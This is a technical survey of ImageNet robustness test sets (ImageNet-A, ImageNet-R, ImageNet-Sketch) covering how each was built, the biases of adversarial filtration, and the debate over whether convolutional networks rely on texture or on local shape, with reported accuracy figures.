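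The objection is much weaker for a ResNet-50 or a DeiT trained only on ImageNet-1K. ImageNet's photographs also came from the web, and some are surely blurred or noisy, but there are about 1.3 million of them, chosen to show their objects recognisably. The doubt is greater for ViTs pretrained on JFT-300M. That dataset is private, so outsiders can't search it for foggy or pixelated pictures, as Li and colleagues did with LAION, or tell how many of the ImageNet-C corruptions were new to the model.

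## ImageNet-A: photographs selected because ResNet-50 fails on them

ImageNet-A measures accuracy on 7,500 unaltered photographs that are unusually hard for image classifiers. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built it by collecting a very large number of photographs and removing those that ResNet-50 could recognise, a method known as adversarial filtration. They released it with ImageNet-O, which tests whether models give low confidence to objects outside ImageNet's classes.

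### How the filter works

Hendrycks and colleagues chose 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes so that any confusion between them would be a serious mistake. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle reveals more about a classifier than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. The team avoided rare classes, classes that have changed since 2012 ("iPod"), vague ones ("spiral"), common backdrops ("valley") and classes that tend to overlap, such as "honeycomb" and "bee house".

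The photographs came from sites including iNaturalist, Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo. Users label pictures of animals on iNaturalist and tag their own pictures on Flickr. ImageNet's own test images would not have been enough, because the filter would have removed every image in some classes.

Hendrycks and colleagues filtered the photographs using two ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K. They fine-tuned one on the 200 classes and ignored the other's outputs for the remaining 800. They had each network classify ten crops of every photograph, and deleted the photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.

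ResNet-50 made some mistakes repeatedly on the remaining photographs, such as confusing Persian cats and lynxes. A second filter therefore kept at most 15 photographs for each confusion. Graduate students who had memorised the class list then selected clear photographs that showed only one of the classes. The manual work took several months.

For dragonflies, the process started with 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925. Keeping at most 15 photographs per wrong answer left 1,452, which must therefore cover at least 97 different wrong answers. The students chose 80 of these, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that the students could have chosen hundreds more with more time.

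ImageNet-A includes only about one in a thousand of the dragonfly photographs collected. The filter removed roughly nine in ten because ResNet-50 recognised the dragonfly in at least one crop or came close. A score of 2% on ImageNet-A therefore doesn't mean that a model fails on 98% of the photographs people upload. This selection produces a large distribution shift, with a Fréchet inception distance of about 50 between ImageNet-A and the ImageNet validation set, compared with about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test sets.

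### Why ResNet-50 scores close to zero

The two filtering networks fail on ImageNet-A because the filter removed every image they classified correctly. The standard ResNet-50 weights that researchers download do no better. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) lists a score of 0.21% in one experiment and 0.00% in another, both below the 0.5% expected from random guessing among 200 classes. A model's score also depends on whether it chooses among 200 classes or all 1,000.

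When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, it classified 2.17% of the 7,500 photographs correctly, or about 163. A new training run starts from different random weights and produces slightly different mistakes, so the new network gets some of the filtered photographs right. It still fails on almost 98% of them, so most of these failures must come from something the networks share, such as their architecture, training images or training recipe, rather than from one particular set of weights. Two other convolutional networks, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16, score 2.16% and 2.63%, while ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on normal ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes.

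Retraining removes only part of the bias against ResNet-50. VGG-16 is several points less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but slightly more accurate on ImageNet-A. AlexNet is about 20 points less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but scores 1.77% on ImageNet-A, almost as high as the retrained ResNet-50. These results are part of a bend in the relation between ImageNet-A accuracy and clean accuracy.

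The effect of the filter is easiest to see with two models. Call the filtering model $A$ and the other model $B$. Leaving aside the manual selection and the confidence rule, $B$'s accuracy on the filtered photographs is

$$\text{accuracy}_B = 1 - P(B\text{ wrong} \mid A\text{ wrong}).$$

This depends on how many mistakes $B$ makes and how many of them are on photographs that $A$ also gets wrong. Suppose both models are 90% accurate on 1,000 photographs, so each gets 100 wrong, and 40 of these are the same photographs. If only the 100 photographs that $A$ gets wrong are kept, $A$ scores 0% on them and $B$ scores 60%. If only the photographs that $B$ gets wrong are kept, the scores are reversed.

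Taesiri and colleagues produced such a reversal with real models when they built ImageNet-Hard, a test made of photographs, drawings and corrupted images that CLIP ViT-L/14 got wrong. CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained on web images and their captions, and ViT-L/14 is the transformer that processes the images. CLIP scores 71.28% on ImageNet-A, compared with 0.21% for the standard ResNet-50. On ImageNet-Hard, CLIP scores 1.86%, while ResNet-50 scores 14.74% and even AlexNet scores 7.34%. These scores don't show that AlexNet is more robust than CLIP, because the images were selected for CLIP's errors.

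A gap between ViT and the standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A is largely an artefact of the filter. A gap between ViT and a retrained ResNet-50 is more informative, but the photographs still favour the ViT, because the filter removed those that ResNet-50 recognises and a ViT does not. The scores alone are not enough to correct for this bias. Measuring how often ResNet-50 succeeds where the ViT fails would require a second test set, built from photographs that the ViT misclassifies.

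The ranking can change on photographs that weren't filtered with a classifier. Taesiri and colleagues compared the standard ResNet-50 with ViT-B/32, which uses 32-pixel patches. Both have a clean accuracy of 75.75%. On ImageNet-A, the ViT scores 9.64% and ResNet-50 scores 0.21%. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs with controlled viewpoints and backgrounds, ResNet-50 leads with 36.18% to the ViT's 30.89%. A lead on ImageNet-A therefore need not carry over to other hard photographs, though a single pair of checkpoints with different training recipes isn't enough to establish which architecture is better.

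### Human accuracy and the types of mistake

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students would classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. This estimate favours humans, because the students had memorised the 200 classes and removed unclear photographs. Still, the gap between 90% and 2% is much too large for practice to explain.

After looking at tens of thousands of candidate photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues described several types of mistake. One is relying on the background. A classifier learns to link a whole image to one label, so it can mistake objects that often appear alongside a class for the class itself. Networks linked wood with nails, snow with shovels, dumpsters with garbage trucks, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds.

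Networks also relied too much on colour and texture, as some of the dragonfly photographs show. They sometimes overgeneralised from shapes, labelling thin lines radiating from a point as a harvestman (a long-legged relative of spiders), bicycles and plain circles as tricycles, and keyboards and calculators as digital clocks. Their predictions were sometimes erratic too, and they labelled different pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

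These descriptions come from looking at examples, and Hendrycks and colleagues didn't count how often each type occurs. ResNet-50 had already misclassified these photographs, so the descriptions are a useful guide to how convolutional networks fail, but a ViT could have other typical mistakes that this collection would miss.

### What raises the score

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to improve accuracy on ImageNet-A by changing the augmentation, the training data and the architecture. All the networks below were trained on ImageNet-1K, and two had additional pretraining.

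| Change | Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17 |
| Augmentation | ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 1.68 |
| Augmentation | ResNet-50 with textures from paintings | 2.30 |
| Augmentation | ResNet-50 with AugMix | 3.8 |
| Augmentation | ResNet-50 with Cutout (blanks out a region) | 4.4 |
| Augmentation | ResNet-50 with Mixup | 6.6 |
| Augmentation | ResNet-50 with CutMix | 7.3 |
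| More data | ResNet-50 pretrained on Places365 (scenes) | 1.56 |
| More data | ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 11.41 |
| Architecture | ResNeXt-50 | 4.81 |
| Architecture | ResNet-152 | 6.1 |
| Architecture | ResNet-50 with Squeeze-and-Excitation | 6.17 |
| Architecture | Res2Net-50 | 14.59 |
| Architecture | Res2Net-152 | 22.4 |
| Architecture | DeiT-tiny | 7.25 |
| Architecture | DeiT-small | 19.0 |
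| Architecture | DeiT-base | 28.2 |

Data augmentation raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by about five points at best. AugMix, which cut ResNet-50's error on the ImageNet-C blurs by 11 points, raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by less than two. Adversarial training lowered it slightly. Methods that help with synthetic corruptions evidently do little for photographs with odd poses or cluttered scenes. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend using ImageNet-A to identify methods that do well only on synthetic shifts.

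Training on ImageNet-A itself didn't help either. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned the new ResNet-50 on 80% of the photographs and tested it on the other 20%, but its accuracy stayed below 2%. The large ViT trained on LAION-C's distortions, however, learned to recognize objects despite them. One likely reason for the difference is that a distortion follows a rule a network can learn, while the photographs in ImageNet-A are hard for many unrelated reasons. There were also only about 30 training photographs per class.

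Pretraining on ImageNet-21K added 9.24 percentage points to accuracy. Some architectural changes added more. A 50-layer Res2Net, a ResNet variant whose blocks process features at several scales, reached 14.59% accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture was a more promising way to improve robustness than augmentation or more labelled data.

Selecting images that ResNet-50 misclassifies biases this comparison in favor of changing the architecture, because the augmentation and data experiments all kept ResNet-50. A Res2Net may do better partly because it is a stronger classifier and partly because its mistakes are less like ResNet-50's. But the selection can't explain all the differences. ResNet-152 has a similar architecture to ResNet-50 and scores almost three times as much, and accuracy within the DeiT family rises from 7.25% to 28.2% as the models get larger.

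DeiT-small's 19.0% is the most relevant figure for comparing ResNet-50 with a ViT of similar size. It is almost 17 points above the newly trained ResNet-50's accuracy. However, Hendrycks and colleagues caution that DeiT's training recipe includes Mixup, which alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy by about 4 points. DeiT-small leads Res2Net-50, another network of similar size, by only 4.4 points in their comparison, and Mixup could account for that lead. DeiT also uses CutMix, which helped ResNet-50 even more, but the gains from the two methods may not be additive or the same for Res2Net. Separating the effects of architecture and training requires a comparison with matched recipes.

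### Background and object size

In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) looked for a more specific reason why the photographs are hard. They noticed that the objects in ImageNet-A are often small, the backgrounds are cluttered, and the surroundings can be unusual for the object. For example, most stingrays in ImageNet are in water, while some in ImageNet-A are on a shore or in the air.

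One study applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that contribute most to a given output, to a ResNeXt-50 on 100 random photographs. The network misclassified 94 of them. In about 70% of those errors, the highlighted region did not overlap the object.

They then tested the idea by cropping. Ten volunteers drew a box around the object in every photograph, and several classifiers received only the contents of the box. The volunteers dropped 127 photographs, 1.7% of the set, because they contained objects from several classes or because nobody could find the named object. One picture with the label "ambulance" contained no ambulance. The rest gave these results:

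| Model | Whole photograph (%) | Cropped object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00 | 25.17 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 4.81 | 29.42 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85 | 34.80 |
| ResNeXt-101 with Squeeze-and-Excitation | 14.17 | 38.03 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09 | 49.29 |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.73 | 59.63 |

AdvProp is a training method that adds adversarially altered images to the ordinary ones.

Cropping removes the background, but it also enlarges the object, because the network scales the crop up to its usual input size. Li and colleagues separated the two effects for ResNet-50 by feeding in the crops at close to their original size. Accuracy was then 16.94%, so about two thirds of the gain came with removing the background and the rest with enlarging the object. Size mattered most for small objects. In 868 photographs, the object's longer side was only 14 to 28 pixels after the usual scaling,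 and doubling the input size for these crops raised accuracy from 7.60% to 27.53%.

ResNet-50 starts at 0% because the photographs were selected for its failures, so almost any substantial change to the input would correct some of its answers. Its rise to 16.94% after cropping therefore probably overestimates the harm done by the background. The other networks are a better guide because they weren't used in the filtering. Cropping removed between 18% and 31% of each network's errors, with the smallest share for EfficientNet-B7 without AdvProp.

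By that measure, background and object size are a major cause of failure but not the main one, because most errors remain when the input shows only the object. Poses, lighting and objects hidden behind other things would account for many of those errors.

Li and colleagues then made a new set, ImageNet-A-Plus, to test these remaining difficulties. They removed photographs that had very small objects or whose crop ResNet-50 could recognise, and cropped the others until the object filled a normal share of the picture, which left 3,286 images. Two people who had practised on ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly classified 79.5% and 76.7% of a sample of 600, and at least one of them was right on 92% of the sample. EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp scored 49.57% on the whole set. ResNet-50 scored 0.00% again, because Li and colleagues had used it to filter the images a second time.

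Whether a classifier should have to cope with a distracting background depends on its use. Li and colleagues point out that in many practical systems a detector first finds the object and the classifier only has to name it. They built such systems from the same networks, and a ResNeXt-101 scored 22.31% inside a detector, compared with 7.43% on its own at the same image size. A low score on ImageNet-A makes the problem look worse than it is for such systems, but clutter and small objects are a normal part of the task for a classifier that works on whole photographs. Photographs that show several of the classes, or none, are mistakes in the test in either case.

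### Zooming and the centre of the image

Cropping by hand requires someone who knows where the object is. Taesiri and colleagues found that enlarging each photograph and keeping only the centre also helps. Without retraining, this raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0.09% to 14.58% for ResNet-50 and from 9.64% to 24.69% for ViT-B/32.

This works because the objects in ImageNet-A tend to be near the middle of the picture. To measure this tendency, Taesiri and colleagues resized each image to 36 scales and cropped it around the centre of each cell in a 3 by 3 grid, which gave 324 versions. For each position, they measured the percentage of images that a model could classify correctly at one or more scales. On ImageNet-A, this percentage was about 25 points higher at the centre than at the worst position. The difference was only about 1 to 5 points on ImageNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

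A model can therefore gain on ImageNet-A by giving more weight to the middle of the picture, without getting better at recognising unusual objects. However, zooming doesn't explain the gap between the two models in this experiment, because ViT-B/32 led ResNet-50 by about 10 points both before and after zooming.

Taesiri and colleagues also counted a photograph as solved if any of the 324 versions led to the right answer. By this standard, ResNet-50 solves 66.68% of ImageNet-A, ViT-B/32 solves 78.03% and CLIP solves 98.45%. Many of these successes could be luck, because 324 independent random guesses among 200 possible answers would include the right one about 80% of the time. A model's answers to versions of the same photograph are far from independent, so it gets fewer lucky hits than that, but nobody knows how many.

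A version with only 36 crops is more informative. ResNet-50 reached 55.68% on it, while Taesiri and colleagues put random guessing at 18%. They used the correct answers to pick the 36 most useful crops, so the score is still an upper limit on what zooming could achieve. The result does suggest that ResNet-50 has learned features that would identify many of these objects, and that it often fails because it sees them at the wrong scale or with too much else in view.

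ViTs rely on backgrounds as well. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ViT-B on just 1,500 ordinary ImageNet photographs, rewarding it for basing its predictions on parts of the object, such as a beak or wings, and penalising it for using the rest of the image. The model's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 16.09% to between 24% and 28%, depending on the experiment. It rose by about 8 points both for classes in the fine-tuning set and for classes outside it, so the model had not just memorised new cues for particular objects.

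Most of the improvement came from the penalty for using the background. When Elisha and colleagues left it out, accuracy fell from 24.11% to 19.14%. Leaving out the reward for using object parts made almost no difference. This experiment supports the cropping results with a different method, since it changed how the model used the photographs without changing the photographs themselves.

### Scores in 2026

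Models trained on large collections of web images now classify most ImageNet-A photographs correctly. In *IronViT*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested several recent vision models by having them match each photograph to written class names, without training on ImageNet's labels. PE-Core-L/14 scored 90.24%, about the same as the 2019 estimate for people. SigLIP2-So400M scored 85.56%, IronViT-Softmax, the paper's own model, scored 81.99%, and C-RADIOv4 scored 80.92%. All four score between 81% and 84% on the ordinary ImageNet validation images. PE-Core is thus more accurate on ImageNet-A than on the validation images, which is possible because ImageNet-A's 200 classes leave out many of ImageNet's finest distinctions.

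These models are transformers, but the architecture alone doesn't produce such scores. The ViT-B that scored 16.09% was trained only on ImageNet, and its clean accuracy of 81.53% was close to theirs. Scale and web data add far more than the 9 points that ImageNet-21K added to ResNet-50, so the early conclusion that architecture mattered more than data now looks wrong.

Some of the improvement may come from earlier exposure to the same or similar photographs, which Huang and colleagues' scores can't distinguish from better recognition. Li and colleagues warned in 2021 that images collected from the internet may have similar origins to those in ImageNet-A. The ImageNet-A photographs came from public websites, and the dataset has been online since 2019. As with ImageNet-C, this concern is much smaller for models trained on ImageNet alone, and ImageNet-A remains difficult for those models.

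## ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch: artworks, toys and drawings

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch measure how well a classifier trained on photographs recognises objects in paintings, toys, embroidery and drawings. These renditions keep much of an object's shape but remove or change its natural texture. For example, a line drawing of a bear has no fur, and a plush bear's fur differs from a real bear's. Hendrycks and colleagues cite evidence that people recognise scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs. The suspicion that convolutional networks depend too much on texture motivated both test sets.

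### The texture-bias hypothesis

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) proposed that texture matters more to convolutional networks than overall shape. In the usual account, by contrast, early layers find edges, later layers combine them into parts such as wheels, and the last layers recognise the whole object. BagNet, a modified ResNet-50 whose features each cover only a small window of the image, gave some support to the texture proposal. With windows of 33 by 33 pixels, the right class is among BagNet's five highest-scoring ones for 86.4% of ImageNet images (its top-5 accuracy), compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A network can therefore do well on ImageNet without using information about how the parts of an object fit together.

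Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks rely on shape or texture by making images in which the two conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the textures of another. Combining 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds with 48 pictures of textures gave 1,280 images in 16 broad categories. All four networks had classified the original objects and textures correctly, so a failure to recognise these could not explain a wrong answer on a combined image. Human participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then chose one of the 16 categories.

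The results count only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People chose the shape in 95.9% of these cases and ResNet-50 in 22.1%. The other convolutional networks also chose the texture more often than the shape. VGG-16 chose the shape in 17.2% of cases, GoogLeNet in 31.2% and AlexNet in 42.9%. Many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

Shape bias alone does not make a network robust. AlexNet classified images by shape almost twice as often as ResNet-50, yet it is far less accurate on ImageNet-C.

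Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether the preference came from the architecture or the training images. They repainted every ImageNet training image in the style of one of 79,434 paintings, chosen at random, and called the result Stylized-ImageNet. The new textures are unrelated to the class, so a network has to learn other features. A ResNet-50 trained only on these images chose the shape 81% of the time, which shows that the same architecture can learn either preference.

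Training only on stylised images lowered clean accuracy from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on ordinary and stylised images together raised it to 74.6%, and further training on ordinary images alone raised it to 76.7%. The network trained only on stylised images was more accurate than the standard one under reduced contrast and several kinds of noise, but not under blur.

Poor results on silhouettes and edge drawings, which contain hardly any texture, don't necessarily show texture bias. The networks did much worse than people on both, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that the networks had been trained only on photographs, so the change in image statistics could explain the failure. The same caution applies to ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. A cartoon differs from a photograph in colours, background and proportions as well as texture, and we can't tell from a low score which of these differences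 caused the mistakes.

### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion from the cue-conflict images. They argue that the supposed texture cue often included colours and bits of outline from the second object, and that style transfer spread it over the background, so the texture class covered more of the image than the shape class. They also object that the human participants answered by clicking on icons showing the categories' outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

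Instead, they weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut images into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape, or used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt smaller parts as well. To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges. To remove colour, they converted the images to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered images into 16 categories. This time the people chose from a list of names.

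The table gives the accuracy that remained after each change, as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

| Observer | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
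| DeiT | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy with much of the texture removed, but only 28% when the image was divided into small pieces. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it depends mainly on local shape, meaning parts of an object and short stretches of outline. The pieces in the two grids are about 75 and 37 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, so ResNet-50 seems to need structures that fit in the larger pieces but not the smaller ones. This suggests structures bigger than a patch of fur and smaller than a whole animal.

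However, the comparison between the two cues is uneven because shuffling removed more of the shape than the filter removed of the texture. In checks that Burgert and colleagues ran with nearly identical settings, smoothing left about 52% of the texture by their measure, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A stronger texture filter might have had a larger effect, but it would also have blurred the edges. Shuffling also creates new edges between the pieces, which could themselves confuse a network. Most of the images were also ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently.

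The disagreement is partly about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture of many bottles side by side as a bottle texture, even though each bottle has a shape. Much of what they call texture would be local shape in the later study's terms. The experiments are consistent with ResNet-50 recognising objects from fairly small regions, whether those contain fur, an ear or a wheel. The stronger claim that it mostly ignores shape does not hold up well.

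The modern training recipe raised ResNet-50's score on the 6 by 6 shuffle from 28% to 62%, close to the ViT's 64%. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some of this gain may come from augmentations that cut rectangles out of training images, since these resemble the shuffled pieces. DeiT's recipe also erases and pastes rectangles, so its 73% may be partly due to the same effect. Still, the results give little support to the idea that transformers prefer overall shape simply because self-attention connects distant patches.

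### How ImageNet-R was built

ImageNet's annotators were told to accept "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." Hendrycks and colleagues reversed this rule to build ImageNet-R (ImageNet-Renditions) in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They collected 30,000 pictures of objects from 200 ImageNet classes in styles such as cartoons, graffiti, embroidery, origami, sculpture, tattoos, toys and video-game graphics.

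Most of the pictures in ImageNet-R came from Flickr, through searches that combined a class with a style, such as "lighthouse cartoon". Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk picked out the pictures that showed a rendition of the class. Graduate students then checked the labels and removed pictures that showed more than one class. Unlike the photographs in ImageNet-A, these pictures did not have to be misclassified to be included.

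Hendrycks and colleagues chose the 200 classes partly by how easy it was to find renditions of them. Strawberries, for example, appear in art much more often than radiators. They also left out classes such as triceratops, for which ImageNet already contains many renditions. They wanted any confusion between the remaining classes to be a serious mistake, but achieved this only partly, because the list includes 31 dog breeds. Two of these, the toy poodle and the standard poodle, differ mainly in size, and a cartoon poodle gives little indication of its size. Some of the errors on ImageNet-R are therefore confusions that a person would make too.

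A fair baseline for ImageNet-R is accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, which Hendrycks and colleagues call ImageNet-200. ResNet-50 has an error of 23.9% on the usual 1,000 classes but 7.9% on ImageNet-200. Its error on ImageNet-R is 63.9%, so changing from photographs to renditions raises its error by 56 percentage points.

### What lowers the error on ImageNet-R

Hendrycks and colleagues compared larger networks, more training data and several kinds of augmentation. The gap in the last column is the difference between the two error rates.

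| Model | Error on ImageNet-200 (%) | Error on ImageNet-R (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 | 56.0 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 7.0 | 62.8 | 55.8 |
| ResNet-50 with CBAM | 7.0 | 63.2 | 56.2 |
| ResNet-50 with speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 54.0 |
| ResNet-50 with Style Transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 49.6 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 51.8 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 50.3 |
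| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 45.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.8 | 58.7 | 51.9 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 6.2 | 57.5 | 51.3 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) with DeepAugment and AugMix | 6.1 | 47.9 | 41.8 |

The gap alone can mislead, since adversarial training narrows it to 43.5 points while raising both error rates.

Style Transfer trains the network on images repainted in the style of artworks, as in Stylized-ImageNet. It lowers the error on ImageNet-R by 5.4 points and raises the error on photographs by one point. The network's clean error on all 1,000 classes is 25.4%, the same as that of the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on ordinary and stylised images together. It is therefore probably that checkpoint or a very similar one, rather than the network that classified images by shape 81% of the time.

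AugMix, which applies random chains of simple operations, does almost as well as Style Transfer without using any paintings, and it also slightly lowers the error on photographs. This suggests that the resemblance between painted textures and the test images is not the main reason Style Transfer helps.

For DeepAugment, Hendrycks and colleagues used two image-to-image networks, one built to compress images and the other to increase their resolution. They randomly altered the networks, for example by setting some weights to zero and changing the sign of others. The altered networks produce images that still show the same object but have odd colours, smears and patterns. Each network produced one distorted copy of the training set, and the researchers trained ResNet-50 on both copies and the original images.

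The choice of network hardly matters. Using only the resolution network gives an error of 60.3% on ImageNet-R, using only the compression network gives 58.5%, and using both gives 57.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried Noise2Net, a small network with random weights and no training at all. Each of its four blocks computes

$$\text{Block}(x) = x + \varepsilon\, f_\Theta(x),$$

where $x$ is the image or the output of the previous block, $f_\Theta$ is a set of convolutions with random weights $\Theta$, and $\varepsilon$ is a random strength between 0.375 and 0.75. The first term preserves the picture and the second adds a random distortion. (This $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the epsilon of adversarial tests.) Noise2Net gives an error of 57.6%, about the same as the two trained networks combined, and adding it to them brings the error down to 56.0%.

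These distortions contain no information about how people draw or sew. They probably help by making fine local patterns unreliable during training, so the network has to use other features too. Hendrycks and colleagues take the results as support for the texture-bias hypothesis, because methods that disturb texture recover some of the lost accuracy. The results do support it, but only indirectly, since the same methods also change colours, contrast and edges, and they help against the corruptions in ImageNet-C, which have little to do with artistic style. Even the best ResNet-50 gets more than half of the renditions wrong.

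Larger networks reduce error about as much as a single augmentation method does, and combining the two reduces it further. ResNet-152 has an error of 58.7%, and ResNeXt-101 trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix has an error of 47.9%.

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K improves ResNet-50 by only 1.1 points, although it uses about ten times as many labelled images. On ImageNet-A, the same kind of pretraining adds more than nine points. ImageNet-21K has many more photographs of objects in different settings, which helps with hard photographs, but its collection rules excluded most drawings and toys.

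Hendrycks and colleagues also conclude that self-attention doesn't help on ImageNet-R. This is weak evidence about ViT, because they tested convolutional networks with small added modules, CBAM and Squeeze-and-Excitation (SE). Both modules reweight the network's channels, and CBAM also reweights positions. Adding SE raised ResNet-152's error slightly, from 58.7% to 60.0%. A ViT is a much larger change, because it uses self-attention instead of convolution to combine information across the image.

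### ImageNet-Sketch

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, introduced ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings that covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each class name, restricted the results to black and white, and collected 100 pictures per class. They then manually removed irrelevant pictures and those of similar but different classes. For classes with fewer than 50 pictures left, they added flipped and rotated copies.

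ImageNet-Sketch covers fewer styles than ImageNet-R but more subjects. Its classes include similar breeds, which ImageNet-R mostly avoids, and its images have almost no colour. AlexNet correctly classifies 56.5% of the clean validation images but 12.0% of the drawings.

Wang and colleagues created the set to test a training method that discourages a network from relying on small patches. They call it patch-wise adversarial regularisation (PAR). Let $g$ be the first layer of the network, with weights $\delta$, and $f$ the rest, with weights $\theta$. The output of $g$ is a grid of $m'$ by $n'$ positions, each describing a small patch of the image $X$. A second, very simple classifier $h$ tries to name the class $y$ from one position at a time. The main network minimises

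$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f(g(X;\delta);\theta),\,y\big)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{m'n'}\sum_{i,j}\ell\big(h(g(X;\delta)_{i,j};\phi),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is the classification loss, $\phi$ are the weights of $h$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term rewards correct answers for the whole image. The minus sign in front of the second rewards features that leave $h$ unable to recognise the class from a single patch. Meanwhile $h$ keeps training to do exactly that.

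This method raises AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 12.0% to 13.1%, and to 14.9% with extra data augmentation. The original and retrained networks both classify 5,025 drawings correctly. Weakening the local cues fixes 1,617 of the original network's mistakes but introduces 1,098 new ones. For instance, the retrained network mistakes three keyboards, two of them with missing keys, for crossword puzzles.

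The original AlexNet labels a stethoscope as a hook, a tricycle as a safety pin and an Afghan hound as a mop. Wang and colleagues attribute these errors to local patterns, such as the curve of the stethoscope or the part of the tricycle that holds the seat. The hound's coat could count as texture, but the other two errors involve local shape. A line drawing removes natural texture and leaves many short curves that can belong to several objects. A network that relies on local shape would therefore also do badly on ImageNet-Sketch, so a low score cannot settle the dispute between Geirhos and colleagues and Burgert and colleagues.

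### Size, labels and shared drawings

The released version of ImageNet-Sketch has 50,889 images, according to *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), although Wang and colleagues give its size as 50,000, with 50 per class. Their original results also point to a higher number, since AlexNet's 6,123 correct answers were 12.04% of the total, which implies about 50,850 images. The difference has almost no effect on scores, but it means that the classes cannot all have exactly 50 drawings.

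The copies are a more serious problem because a flipped drawing is not new evidence about a model. A network that recognises the original will usually recognise its mirror image. Accuracy on a class with few original drawings is therefore less reliable than accuracy on 50 different drawings. When Hendrycks and colleagues reused the drawings, they also found that some images were completely black and that the whole "pirate ship" class contained the wrong pictures.

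Some images in both test sets are not renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues hand-checked 1,000 images from each set. In ImageNet-Sketch, they judged 937 to be renditions, 49 to be natural photographs and 14 to be unclear. In ImageNet-R, they judged 859 to be renditions, 22 to be photographs and 119 to be unclear. Many of the unclear images are probably not mistakes, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately looked for tattoos, and the hand-check rules count a tattoo as unclear if much of the skin is visible. An automatic classifier that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained for the same task gives a much higher share of photographs in ImageNet-R, 9.75%, but the hand count of about 2% is more trustworthy.

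ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch also overlap, because Hendrycks and colleagues added the ImageNet-Sketch drawings for ImageNet-R's 200 classes to ImageNet-R, after removing mirrored duplicates, black images and the pirate ships. ImageNet-Sketch has about 51 images per class, so ImageNet-R could contain up to about 10,000 of these drawings, a third of its images.

This overlap matters when a method improves on both tests. Suppose the shared drawings make up a fraction $w$ of ImageNet-R, and a model has accuracy $a$ on them and $b$ on the other renditions. Its score is then

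$$\text{accuracy on ImageNet-R} = wa + (1-w)b.$$

If $w$ is one third and a method raises $a$ by nine points, the ImageNet-R score rises by three points even if accuracy on paintings, toys and tattoos stays the same. Gains on both tests are therefore not independent evidence of improvement. Reporting ImageNet-R scores separately for each style, or without the shared drawings, would solve this problem.

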